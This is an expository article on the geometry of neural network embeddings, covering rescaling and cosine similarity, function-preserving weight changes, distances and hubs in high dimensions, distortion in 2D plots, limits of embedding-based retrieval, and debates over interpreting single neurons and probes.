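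To keep a model from fitting noise, engineers add a penalty for large numbers to the training objective. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item tables, all rescalings are equally good solutions. In a model with as many coordinates as items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero. Another gives quite different similarities but the same predictions. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five known clusters. Three rescalings of a single trained model, none of them extreme, gave very different similarities between items.

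Penalising the two tables separately removes the freedom and gives unique cosine similarities. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these match what people mean by similarity, and they report that penalising the product gave more accurate predictions in earlier experiments. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they conjecture that deep networks have similar or worse problems.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training. If training requires every item to lie at distance 1 from the origin, coordinates can't be freely rescaled, because that would move items off the sphere. Scaling the items to length 1 after training does not fix the problem, because the accidental stretching has already altered the angles. By this standard, FaceNet's distances are safe, since its training placed the faces on a sphere and optimized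 the distances directly.

Bouhsine's proof omits a special case. Two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 keeps both items on the sphere but raises their similarity to 0.5. Such a coincidence is unlikely with many varied items, so the practical advice still holds. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) instead recommends relying on quantities that no permitted change of coordinates affects.

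### One function, many layouts

Hidden layers (those between input and output) allow much more than stretching. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full range of hidden-layer changes that preserve the output of linear networks with two layers of weights. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations and W₂ turns those into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but can rotate, shear and stretch the hidden points. The hidden layer can also carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels it out.

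Braun and colleagues used this freedom in a network that assigns items to positions in a hierarchy. They chose weights that place the items' hidden points along the outline of an elephant. The network still solves the task perfectly, but its similarity matrix doesn't reflect the hierarchy. When they let the weights drift randomly among solutions that compute the same function, a probe trained at the start soon became inaccurate. Conversely, networks that compute different functions can share a hidden layout, because the difference may lie entirely in W₂.

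Braun and colleagues then took a network with 1,024 ReLU units, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set. This result is weaker than the linear one, because the network's probabilities and its answers to new images could have changed. They also tried adjustments that preserve the output for every input, and these too hid the digit classes in the similarity matrix.

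Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks. Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), a task with four inputs at the corners of a square. The right label is 1 if the two coordinates have different signs and 0 if they have the same sign. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units from random starting weights, and 296 reached almost zero error. The solutions were mostly of six types, which form two families. One family relies on the difference between the coordinates and the other on their sum. Here is one network from each, rescaled to give whole numbers, with a positive output meaning label 1:

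- Network A: 2 × max(0, d) − max(0, d + 2) + 1, where d = x₂ − x₁
- Network B: max(0, s + 2) − 2 × max(0, s) − 1, where s = x₁ + x₂

A and B both output +1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and −1 for the other two corners of the square. They are still different functions, because at the centre A outputs −1 and B outputs +1.

The table gives the similarity of each pair of corners as the dot product of their hidden activations, the measure Theiss and colleagues use. The last column is for network A with a third hidden unit, which computes 10 × max(0, s + 2) and has an outgoing weight of zero.

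| Pair of inputs | A | B | A with extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 800 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 808 |

The similarities in A and B have a correlation of −0.03, although the networks give identical answers to all four inputs. The extra unit cannot affect the output, so the enlarged network computes the same function as A. But its similarities have a correlation of only −0.02 with A's, and of more than 0.999 with those of B, which computes a different function. A researcher who compared only the similarity matrices would match the enlarged network with B instead of A.

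Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes to the weights affects the hidden layer in just three ways:

- addition: new units appear that have no outgoing weight, or whose contributions cancel each other out
- duplication: copies of a unit share the work of the original
- scaling: a unit's activations grow or shrink while its outgoing weights compensate

Any of these steps can also be reversed. The hidden layer can't be changed arbitrarily, because at least one unit has to remain for every bend in the function that comes from a ReLU unit. But the other units can outweigh these in the similarity matrix.

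The wider the hidden layer, the more room there is for this. For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues show that the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference matrix, such as one measured in a brain, grows with the number of units until it reaches a limit, and the limit is the same whatever function the network computes. With a set of P inputs in general position, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation as close as one likes to +1 or −1. For ten photographs that is 44 extra units, and for a hundred it is 4,949. ("In general position" rules out coincidences such as three inputs on one line, and P can be at most one more than the number of input values, which is no obstacle with photographs.)

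These proofs concern networks with one hidden layer. In a deep classifier, an engineer could still change the geometry without changing the function, by rescaling a ReLU unit or adding an idle one. Deep networks can also allow other such changes, for example when an intermediate layer discards distinctions between inputs. Theiss and colleagues do not claim to have found every change that preserves a function, and there is no complete account of how far the geometry of deep networks can vary.

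### Why some axes are special

A nonlinear network allows fewer changes of coordinates than a linear one, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating the point (1, −1) by 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which rotates to (0.71, 0.71). Because the order matters, later weights cannot in general undo a rotation made before a ReLU. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove that the only linear changes a ReLU layer can pass on intact are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. This makes the axes of single units special among the directions in the space.

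Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with an accuracy of about 87%. They altered the weights just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the later layers. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and rescaling of the units than after a random rotation.

They also measured what share of the units in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, respond to something people have a name for. That share fell when they replaced the units with rotated combinations of them. In a version of the network without a ReLU at that point, rotation made no such difference. This gives researchers some justification for interpreting single units, but only in layers with a suitable nonlinearity. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) adds that, although the choice of axes matters, networks don't need one particular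 set of axes to reach the same accuracy.

The explanation by nearest neighbours still fails even if the axes are special. ReLU allows positive rescaling of individual units, and rescaling one unit this way was enough to make the archived dog the nearest neighbour. A unit may respond to whiskers in both versions of a network, but the architecture doesn't fix how much a difference in whiskers adds to the distance between two photographs.

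### How training could settle the geometry

The rescaled cat network has much larger weights than the original. The first unit's outgoing weights are 2, 1 and −2, so their squares add up to 9. Suppose that the squares of its incoming weights and bias also add up to 9, for a total of 18. After the rescaling, the total is 900 + 0.09 = 900.09. Every scale other than the original gives more than 18. If training favours small weights, as it does with the common penalty called weight decay, it therefore settles the scale, and with it the nearest neighbour. (With different incoming weights, it would settle on a different scale.)

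For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that all solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same similarity matrix, even though the hidden points can still rotate. Minimising the squared activations plus the squared outgoing weights also gives a unique matrix, but generally a different one, so the geometry depends on what training minimises. In the hierarchy task, the second matrix reflects the hierarchy, whereas the first mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs.

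Braun and colleagues also found that such solutions are needed for resistance to noise in the weights, but not for good performance on new data or resistance to noise in the inputs. On average, the solutions that satisfy the second rule suffer least from noisy weights. In ReLU networks trained on digits, adding idle units or rescaling existing ones likewise made the error rise faster when the weights were noisy. Orderly layouts would therefore be useful in brains, whose connections fluctuate. In artificial networks, whose weights normally stay fixed after training, the reason to expect them is that training often, but not always, finds small weights.

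Theiss and colleagues obtain a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions, which all six types of XOR solution meet, choosing the smallest weights removes the idle units' contribution to the similarity matrix and weights each remaining feature by how much it contributes to the function. Using the smallest weights restores network A's geometry after the idle unit is added, but the similarities in A and B still correlate at −0.03. This is because the rule selects one geometry for each function, and the two functions differ away from the corners. A classifier's labels for a set of test photographs therefore don't determine its layout, even if its weights are as small as possible.

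Yao and colleagues agree that training produces one particular set of weights with a definite geometry, which one could take as a reason to disregard the alternatives. But they point out that a claim about that geometry is then a claim about those weights and how they came about. To generalise it, researchers have to show that the geometry stays the same across training runs. Laakso and Cottrell's small colour networks passed a test of this kind.

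The evidence for larger networks is mixed. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another trained from different random weights. The connection could only reorder and rescale units. At most of the layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10%. It fell even less when the connection could be any linear map, so the two networks were not just reordered and rescaled copies of each other.

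Even when an embedding's geometry depends on the weights, it can indicate something about what other systems could learn from the embedding. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) train a probe on each of two embeddings of the same inputs, with a penalty on large probe weights. They average the agreement between the two probes over many random tasks and show that this average is equivalent to centred kernel alignment, a popular score for comparing similarity matrices. A high score therefore means that probes trained on the two embeddings would give similar outputs on average, though the average includes many tasks that nobody would set.

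Stretching matters here because of the penalty on a probe's weights. In the rescaled cat network, a new probe needs only a tenth of the original weight to use the first coordinate, so it incurs a smaller penalty for using whatever that coordinate measures. The existing readout already compensates for the stretch, so it still classifies the photograph as "cat".

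## Why distances in hundreds of dimensions do not behave like distances on a map

Even if training determines a network's geometry, picturing it as a map can mislead. When points are scattered at random in hundreds of dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is not much closer than its farthest, and there are usually no points near the middle. On a map, a town may be a thousand times closer to its nearest neighbour than to its farthest, and there are usually towns in the middle of a country.

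### Almost every pair is equally far apart

Suppose we draw every coordinate of every point independently from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. The distance between two such points in d dimensions follows in a few steps:

1. Along one coordinate, the difference between the points has mean 0 and variance 2.
2. The square of that difference has mean 2 and variance 8.
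3. The squared distance adds up d of these squares, so its mean is 2d and its standard deviation is √(8d), which is √(2/d) of the mean.
4. Taking a square root roughly halves small percentage differences, so the distance itself varies by about 1/√(2d) of its mean.

In 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, the average distance is 39.2 and the standard deviation is 1.0, or 2.6% of the average. In two dimensions, the standard deviation is 52% of the average, though the shortcut in the last step gives 50%. About 18% of pairs in two dimensions are less than half the average distance apart, but in 768 dimensions practically none are. A typical point in 768 dimensions with 10,000 others around it has its nearest neighbour at a distance of roughly 36, and the farthest point is less than 20% farther away than the nearest.

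Angles between random directions cluster too, mostly near 90 degrees. Two random directions in d dimensions can be written as vectors u and v of length 1. If we rotate the space so that v lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is u's first coordinate. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The coordinate itself averages zero, so the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

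| | 2 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of distance, as a share of the mean | 52% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.71 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Range of the middle 95% of angles | 5° to 175° | 86° to 94° | 88° to 92° |

A cosine similarity of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. In a plane, 44% of random pairs of directions have a higher similarity than that. In 768 dimensions, 0.2 is more than five standard deviations above the random-pair average of zero, so it would be strong evidence that two directions are related, provided that unrelated directions really are random. A 768-dimensional space can also hold far more than 768 directions that are almost at right angles to one another, which the superposition hypothesis relies on.

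The points' distance from the centre also varies little, with a mean of 27.7 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so the points form a thin shell around an empty middle. If a category's examples were arranged this way, each would be closer to the centroid than to almost any other example, but none would be near the centroid. It would then be wrong to call the centroid a "typical" cat, though it is a useful reference point.

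Distances are still useful for telling categories apart. Suppose cats and dogs each form a cloud like this one, with centres 15 apart. Two cats are then 39.2 apart on average, and a cat and a dog are 42.0 apart. That 7% gap would hardly matter on a map, but here it means a cat photograph is closer to a randomly chosen cat than to a randomly chosen dog about 98% of the time.

### Why real embeddings are less extreme

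Real coordinates depend on one another, and some directions vary much more than others. For Gaussian points, the spread of distances depends on an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the independent directions. If 10 of 768 directions have a variance of 10 and the rest have 0.1, the effective number is about 31. Distances then vary by about 13% of their mean, compared with 2.6% if all 768 directions had equal variance.

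*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) estimated how many dimensions each of 50 data sets really occupies. A set with 216 coordinates occupied about 8, and a set of film reviews with 11,885 coordinates occupied about 55. The data were tables of measurements, gene data and word counts, not neural embeddings, so the exact numbers don't carry over.

In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into points with 768 coordinates. The two directions with the most variance accounted for 6.6% of the total, compared with 0.26% if all directions had varied equally. The distances between paragraphs still tended to be similar. Real embeddings can therefore vary much less evenly across directions than random points do, and still have distances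 unlike those on a map.

### A few points become everyone's neighbour

Radovanović and colleagues counted how often each point appears among the nearest neighbours of the others. They took 10,000 random points and listed the five nearest neighbours of each, so a point appears in five lists on average, whatever the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, most points were close to that average. In 100 dimensions, some points drawn from a Gaussian distribution appeared in several hundred lists. Such points are called hubs, and points that appear in few or no lists are called antihubs.

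Hubs arise because some points are slightly closer to the centre than others. In 768 dimensions, a point that is two standard deviations closer to the centre than average is also about 1 unit closer, on average, to the other points. That is a large advantage when most distances are within 2 units of 39. On a map, a central town has no such advantage, because a coastal village has other villages right next to it.

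In the 50 data sets, hubness (measured by how lopsided the counts were) correlated more strongly with the estimated number of occupied dimensions (0.80) than with the number of coordinates (0.62). Radovanović and colleagues also shuffled the values within each coordinate, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the dependencies between coordinates. This increased hubness in most of the high-dimensional sets. Real data usually form several clusters, and the hubs tended to lie near their centres.

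Hubs further weaken explanations by nearest example. If one of the training photographs closest to a new one is a hub, it will also turn up for hundreds of other inputs, so its appearance reveals little about the new photograph. A mislabelled hub would spoil many explanations, while an antihub would never appear, however instructive it might be. Although distances are symmetric, neighbour rankings are not, as in Tversky's example of North Korea and China. A hub can be the nearest neighbour of hundreds of points but has only one nearest neighbour itself. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for detecting and reducing hubs, mentions odd music recommendations as a practical result.

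Anyone who offers such explanations can check how often each example appears in other inputs' lists. Scaling all points to length 1 sometimes helps, because points around the origin are then all equally far from the centre. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that, in a test with Gaussian data, this reduced the skewness of the counts from 11.62 to 0.37 (symmetric counts have a skewness of zero). But real clusters are rarely centred on the origin, so a hub can remain in the middle of each one. Hubs can also be meaningful. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) links some hubs in language models to words that are common in the given context.

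### What a two-dimensional plot can keep

Researchers often show an embedding space as a scatter plot with coloured clusters, but flattening the space distorts its distances. On a page, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, whereas in 768 dimensions 769 points can. A method that tries to reproduce nearly equal distances among thousands of points therefore cannot succeed in two dimensions. Multidimensional scaling, for example, turned the Wikipedia paragraphs into a fuzzy cloud.

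The two most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to keep near neighbours together. They find each point's neighbours in the original space, then move dots around the page as if neighbours attracted each other and all dots repelled each other, until the layout settles. UMAP's stronger attraction makes its clusters tighter. Both methods produced clusters of paragraphs on recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. Neither is designed to preserve how far apart the clusters are, and the axes have no meaning, since a rotated plot would be equally valid.

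De Bodt and colleagues compared six flattening methods on the paragraphs, two sets of cell data and a set of human genomes. They measured what share of each point's ten nearest neighbours remained its nearest neighbours in the plot, and how well distances in the plot correlated with the original distances. The t-SNE plots kept the most neighbours. Multidimensional scaling and principal component analysis, which plots the two directions of greatest variance, best preserved overall distances. A plot that is good for finding similar items can be poor for judging whether cats are closer to dogs than to cars.

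The plots can also hide doubtful cases. De Bodt and colleagues note that in the genome data, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. A photograph close to the border between cat and dog could appear deep inside the cat cluster. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE can't show any point as an extreme outlier, whatever the data. It also gives an example in which the original distances are almost equal but the plot contains two clear clusters.

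Rerunning the method is only a partial check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) points out that clusters and outliers change between runs on some data sets, while on others the layout is very stable even though it fits noise. It recommends showing readers this variation. De Bodt and colleagues advise trying several methods, reporting the share of neighbours preserved, and removing tick marks from t-SNE and UMAP plots so that nobody tries to measure distances. Above all, they recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses and testing these on the original data. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) similarly warns against interpreting distances between clusters or running statistical tests on the flattened coordinates.

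### What dot products cannot express

Hundreds of dimensions offer a lot of room, but not unlimited room. Many search systems give every document and query an embedding, and return the documents whose dot products with the query are largest. A classifier's readout does much the same, with a photograph as the query and the categories as documents. Suppose four documents lie on a circle around the origin, at north, east, south and west. A query pointing north ranks the north document first and the south document last, and no query returns north and south as its top two. Moving the documents around the circle doesn't help, because they still form a four-sided figure, and no query can return two opposite corners as its top two. With a third coordinate, the documents can lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, where any pair can be the top two for some query.

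Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give a general limit for n documents and queries of length 1. They require that for every possible set of k documents, some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. This is possible only if

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is a packing argument. Queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around all the queries don't overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, and volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, which limits how many there can be. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, every pair requires at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 at least 425, and every set of 1,000 at least 3,296.

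To find out how much training can achieve, Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, trying to make every pair of documents the top two results for some query. They failed at 10 documents with 4 coordinates, at 47 documents with 12 coordinates, and at 626 documents with 45 coordinates. They also built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short texts about what people like, with 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?" Each question has two correct texts, drawn from a pool of 46. The best model with one vector per text found only 18.9% of the correct texts in its first 100 results, while a traditional word-matching method found 93.6%.

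These failures are weaker evidence for a geometric limit than they appear. The directly fitted vectors needed only 12 coordinates for 46 documents, yet models with up to 4,096 coordinates couldn't solve a version of LIMIT containing only those 46 documents. The direct fitting may not have reached the geometric limit either. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) cites an earlier result that 2k coordinates are enough for every set of k documents, if any gap between scores counts, however small. So 4 coordinates are enough for all pairs from any number of documents, although the gaps become too small to use in practice.

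Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that even the largest possible gaps require a number of dimensions proportional to only k·log(n/k). With k fixed, each doubling of the number of documents, n, adds the same small number of dimensions. They also found that a different training objective succeeded with far fewer dimensions than the one Weller and colleagues used.

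In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) left the document embeddings of 20 data sets unchanged and calculated the best position for each query directly. On nearly all the sets, those positions retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents, but trained models rarely placed queries well enough to retrieve half. On LIMIT, one model answered its training questions perfectly but found 6.8% of the correct texts for new ones. The test covers only questions in the data sets, so it doesn't refute the theorem, but it suggests that the models' poor scores come mostly from the difficulty of learning where to put a query.

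*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) derives a similar requirement for a readout. If there are enough labels, the readout needs 2k coordinates to be able to split the probability evenly among any k of them. AlexNet easily meets this requirement because it has about four times as many coordinates as categories. The requirement is harder to meet for nearest neighbours, because a photograph can resemble others in breed, pose, lighting or background, and each combination of these gives a different set of similar photographs. Once there are enough photographs, one fixed layout with usable gaps can't make every such set the nearest neighbours of some point.

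## Naming the dimensions: what neurons, probes and learned features show

The position of a photograph's point does not by itself show whether breed, pose or background mattered. If the coordinates had names, someone could give a more useful explanation, such as "because of the whiskers and pointed ears" instead of "because the point is at (1.5, 1.0)". Researchers first tried to name single neurons. When that proved difficult, many turned to directions that combine several neurons.

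### A neuron for cats and cars

The usual way to name a neuron is to collect the images to which it responds most strongly and look for something they share. Researchers can also start from random noise and adjust the pixels to maximize the neuron's activation. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used both methods on InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014. Many neurons had plausible names, such as curves at a certain angle or the heads of dogs. But neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The team concluded that these had nothing in common, because some of the artificial images that excited the neuron showed eyes and whiskers and others showed shiny car fronts.

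Such neurons are called polysemantic, and superposition became the leading explanation for them. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so the hypothesis is that it gives each concept a direction instead of its own neuron. The essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The five directions can be spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A later layer can check for a concept by taking the dot product of the two neurons' activations with that concept's direction.

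| Concepts present | Dog | Apple | Heart | Eye | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only a dog is present, the dog reading is the highest, and a ReLU unit with a bias of −0.31 sets all the others to zero. When a dog and a heart are both present, the highest reading is for an apple, which is absent. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur together. The errors are much smaller in thousands of dimensions, which have room for a great many directions almost at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), trained small networks on artificial data and found this five-sided arrangement when each feature was rarely present. Their result shows that networks can learn superposition, but it doesn't establish that InceptionV1 did.

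If InceptionV1 did, we would learn little from the name of a single coordinate. Cats and cars might share a neuron just because they seldom appear in the same picture, and after another training run, cats might share one with teapots instead.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. This can happen when the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. In the worked example's cat network, suppose (1, 1) means "animal" and (1, −1) means "more cat than dog". Both neurons respond to both properties, even though the network has a neuron for each property. A neuron with mixed responses is therefore weak evidence that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

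### Cammarata's V shape

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition, a reading he had helped to establish, was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also excite the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for foxes' faces, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

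"V shape" is a better name than "cats and cars" if it predicts responses to objects that are neither. The pool table supports the name, but a few well-chosen pictures can't establish how much of the neuron's behaviour it captures. A stricter test would have people rate a random sample of images for pointedness, without knowing the neuron's activations, and then check how well the ratings predict those activations. The name also has to account for the cat legs, which are less obviously V-shaped. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. That is a more modest claim than calling it a pure V detector, since the neuron might respond more strongly to a V with whiskers than to one without.

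Cammarata blames the confusion partly on InceptionV1's architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow, and partly on weak tools. When he first studied the neurons in its last layer, almost none were interpretable. He reports that with later improvements to the architecture, and without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This is the essay's most important figure for image recognition, because the readout uses the last layer's coordinates. But it applies to the altered networks and doesn't make the original InceptionV1 any easier to interpret.

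Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it learns. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another example, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron fired for "pr" but also for encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr".

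The decoded addresses are persuasive because Cammarata couldn't have seen the "pr" beforehand. Other connections are easier to invent. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay about Cammarata's work, describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and explains that Italy produces all of them. Many countries make several of those things, and a person determined to find a connection usually will. For the name "made in Italy" to be right, the neuron would have to ignore a Japanese sports car.

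### Counting readable neurons

Cammarata's case for language models rests on audits, which earlier work makes look more dramatic than they may be.

| Model | What the audit counted | Criterion | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | a written explanation predicts the activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | random sample of 500 neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
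| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | "poles" of neurons | one main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |

The 2023 figure comes from an OpenAI project in which the language model GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on other passages from the explanation alone. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations, and 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7. The test is demanding because a neuron whose strongest responses all concern baseball would fail if its weaker, far more numerous responses did not fit the explanation.

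For the 2026 sample, Cammarata used newer AI tools and judged whether each neuron had one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points, so sampling chance doesn't explain the jump from 1.7% to 70%. It is unclear how much of the jump comes from better explanations and how much from an easier criterion. thezvi warns that the change from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison, since the models also differ.

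A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. In the Qwen3-32B audit, about 7% of poles had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained, though HeadTopics notes that these figures depend on the thresholds. Counting poles is reasonable if the two ends do different things, but it makes single neurons look simpler. If 90% of poles had one main job, independently of the other end, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each end, and even those might have two jobs in all.

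Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata would treat a neuron's two or three meanings as belonging together in a single unit. So part of the dispute is about what to call a neuron that detects both "diy" and "do it yourself". Publishing the neurons, the explanations and the scoring rules could settle the rest. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and he left the details to a technical companion paper that had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute.

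Other critics doubt that naming neurons would achieve much even if the names were correct. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing what the network does with it. The last two hidden layers of AlexNet, for example, have 8,192 neurons in total, connected by almost 16.8 million weights.

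Nanda also worries that neurons may do something in combination that nobody would guess from their separate names. The problem is milder in a classifier's readout, which only adds up weighted coordinates, but it remains. Suppose one coordinate measures V shapes and has a value of 2, with readout weights of 1.5 for cat and 1.4 for car. It adds 3.0 to the cat logit and 2.8 to the car logit. The V shape therefore accounts for a large part of the cat logit, but it favors cat over car by only 0.2, so it explains almost nothing about why the network answered "cat" rather than "car".

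Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B fires for a prompt about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both of these seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

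Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's optimism with a more explicit criterion, and they checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. But they only counted concepts contributed at the same time, so a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another could still meet the criterion. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons were generally related to the fact. Explaining one answer may therefore require a long list of neurons, even if each is interpretable.

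### What a probe finds

A probe starts from the property instead of the neuron. To look for a direction that separates indoor from outdoor photographs, a researcher labels a few thousand of them, runs them through the frozen network and stores the embeddings. The simplest probe then subtracts the average outdoor point from the average indoor point. If the averages in the cat network are (2.0, 1.0) indoors and (1.0, 1.5) outdoors, the difference is (1.0, −0.5), and the midpoint is (1.5, 1.25). For a new point (a, b), the probe computes

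z = 1.0 × (a − 1.5) − 0.5 × (b − 1.25)

and answers "indoor" if z is positive. The cat photograph at (1.5, 1.0) gets 0.125, so it is just on the indoor side.

More often, researchers let a computer choose the weights. It turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. This method can give a different direction from the averages because it accounts for how the coordinates vary within each group. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.

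A probe can succeed even if no neuron is dedicated to the property. ResNet-50 produces an embedding with 2,048 coordinates. When classifying images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, a probe that uses a random fifth of these coordinates comes within 5% of the accuracy of one that uses them all. The information is spread so widely that very different sets of neurons work. A good probe therefore finds one usable direction, and there may be many others.

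With this many coordinates, a probe can also find patterns that aren't there. In d dimensions, a probe can perfectly separate d + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled. If a researcher labelled each of 2,049 photographs by tossing a coin, a probe on the ResNet-50 embedding could reproduce every label. With twice as many photographs, it could still reproduce half of all possible sets of labels. Accuracy on the training photographs is therefore no evidence of a real pattern, and the researcher has to test the probe on new ones.

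Testing a probe on new examples isn't always enough. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave every word in a vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it from a language model's embeddings. A powerful probe can do well on new sentences by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend reporting how much better a probe does on the real property than on the arbitrary labels.

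A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the property. Suppose 90% of the cats in a collection are indoors and 90% of the cars are outdoors. A probe that only distinguishes cats from cars gets 90% of the indoor-outdoor labels right, and it will do about as well on new photographs from the same collection. Testing it on photographs of cats in gardens and cars in showrooms reveals the problem, because it gets every one of those wrong.

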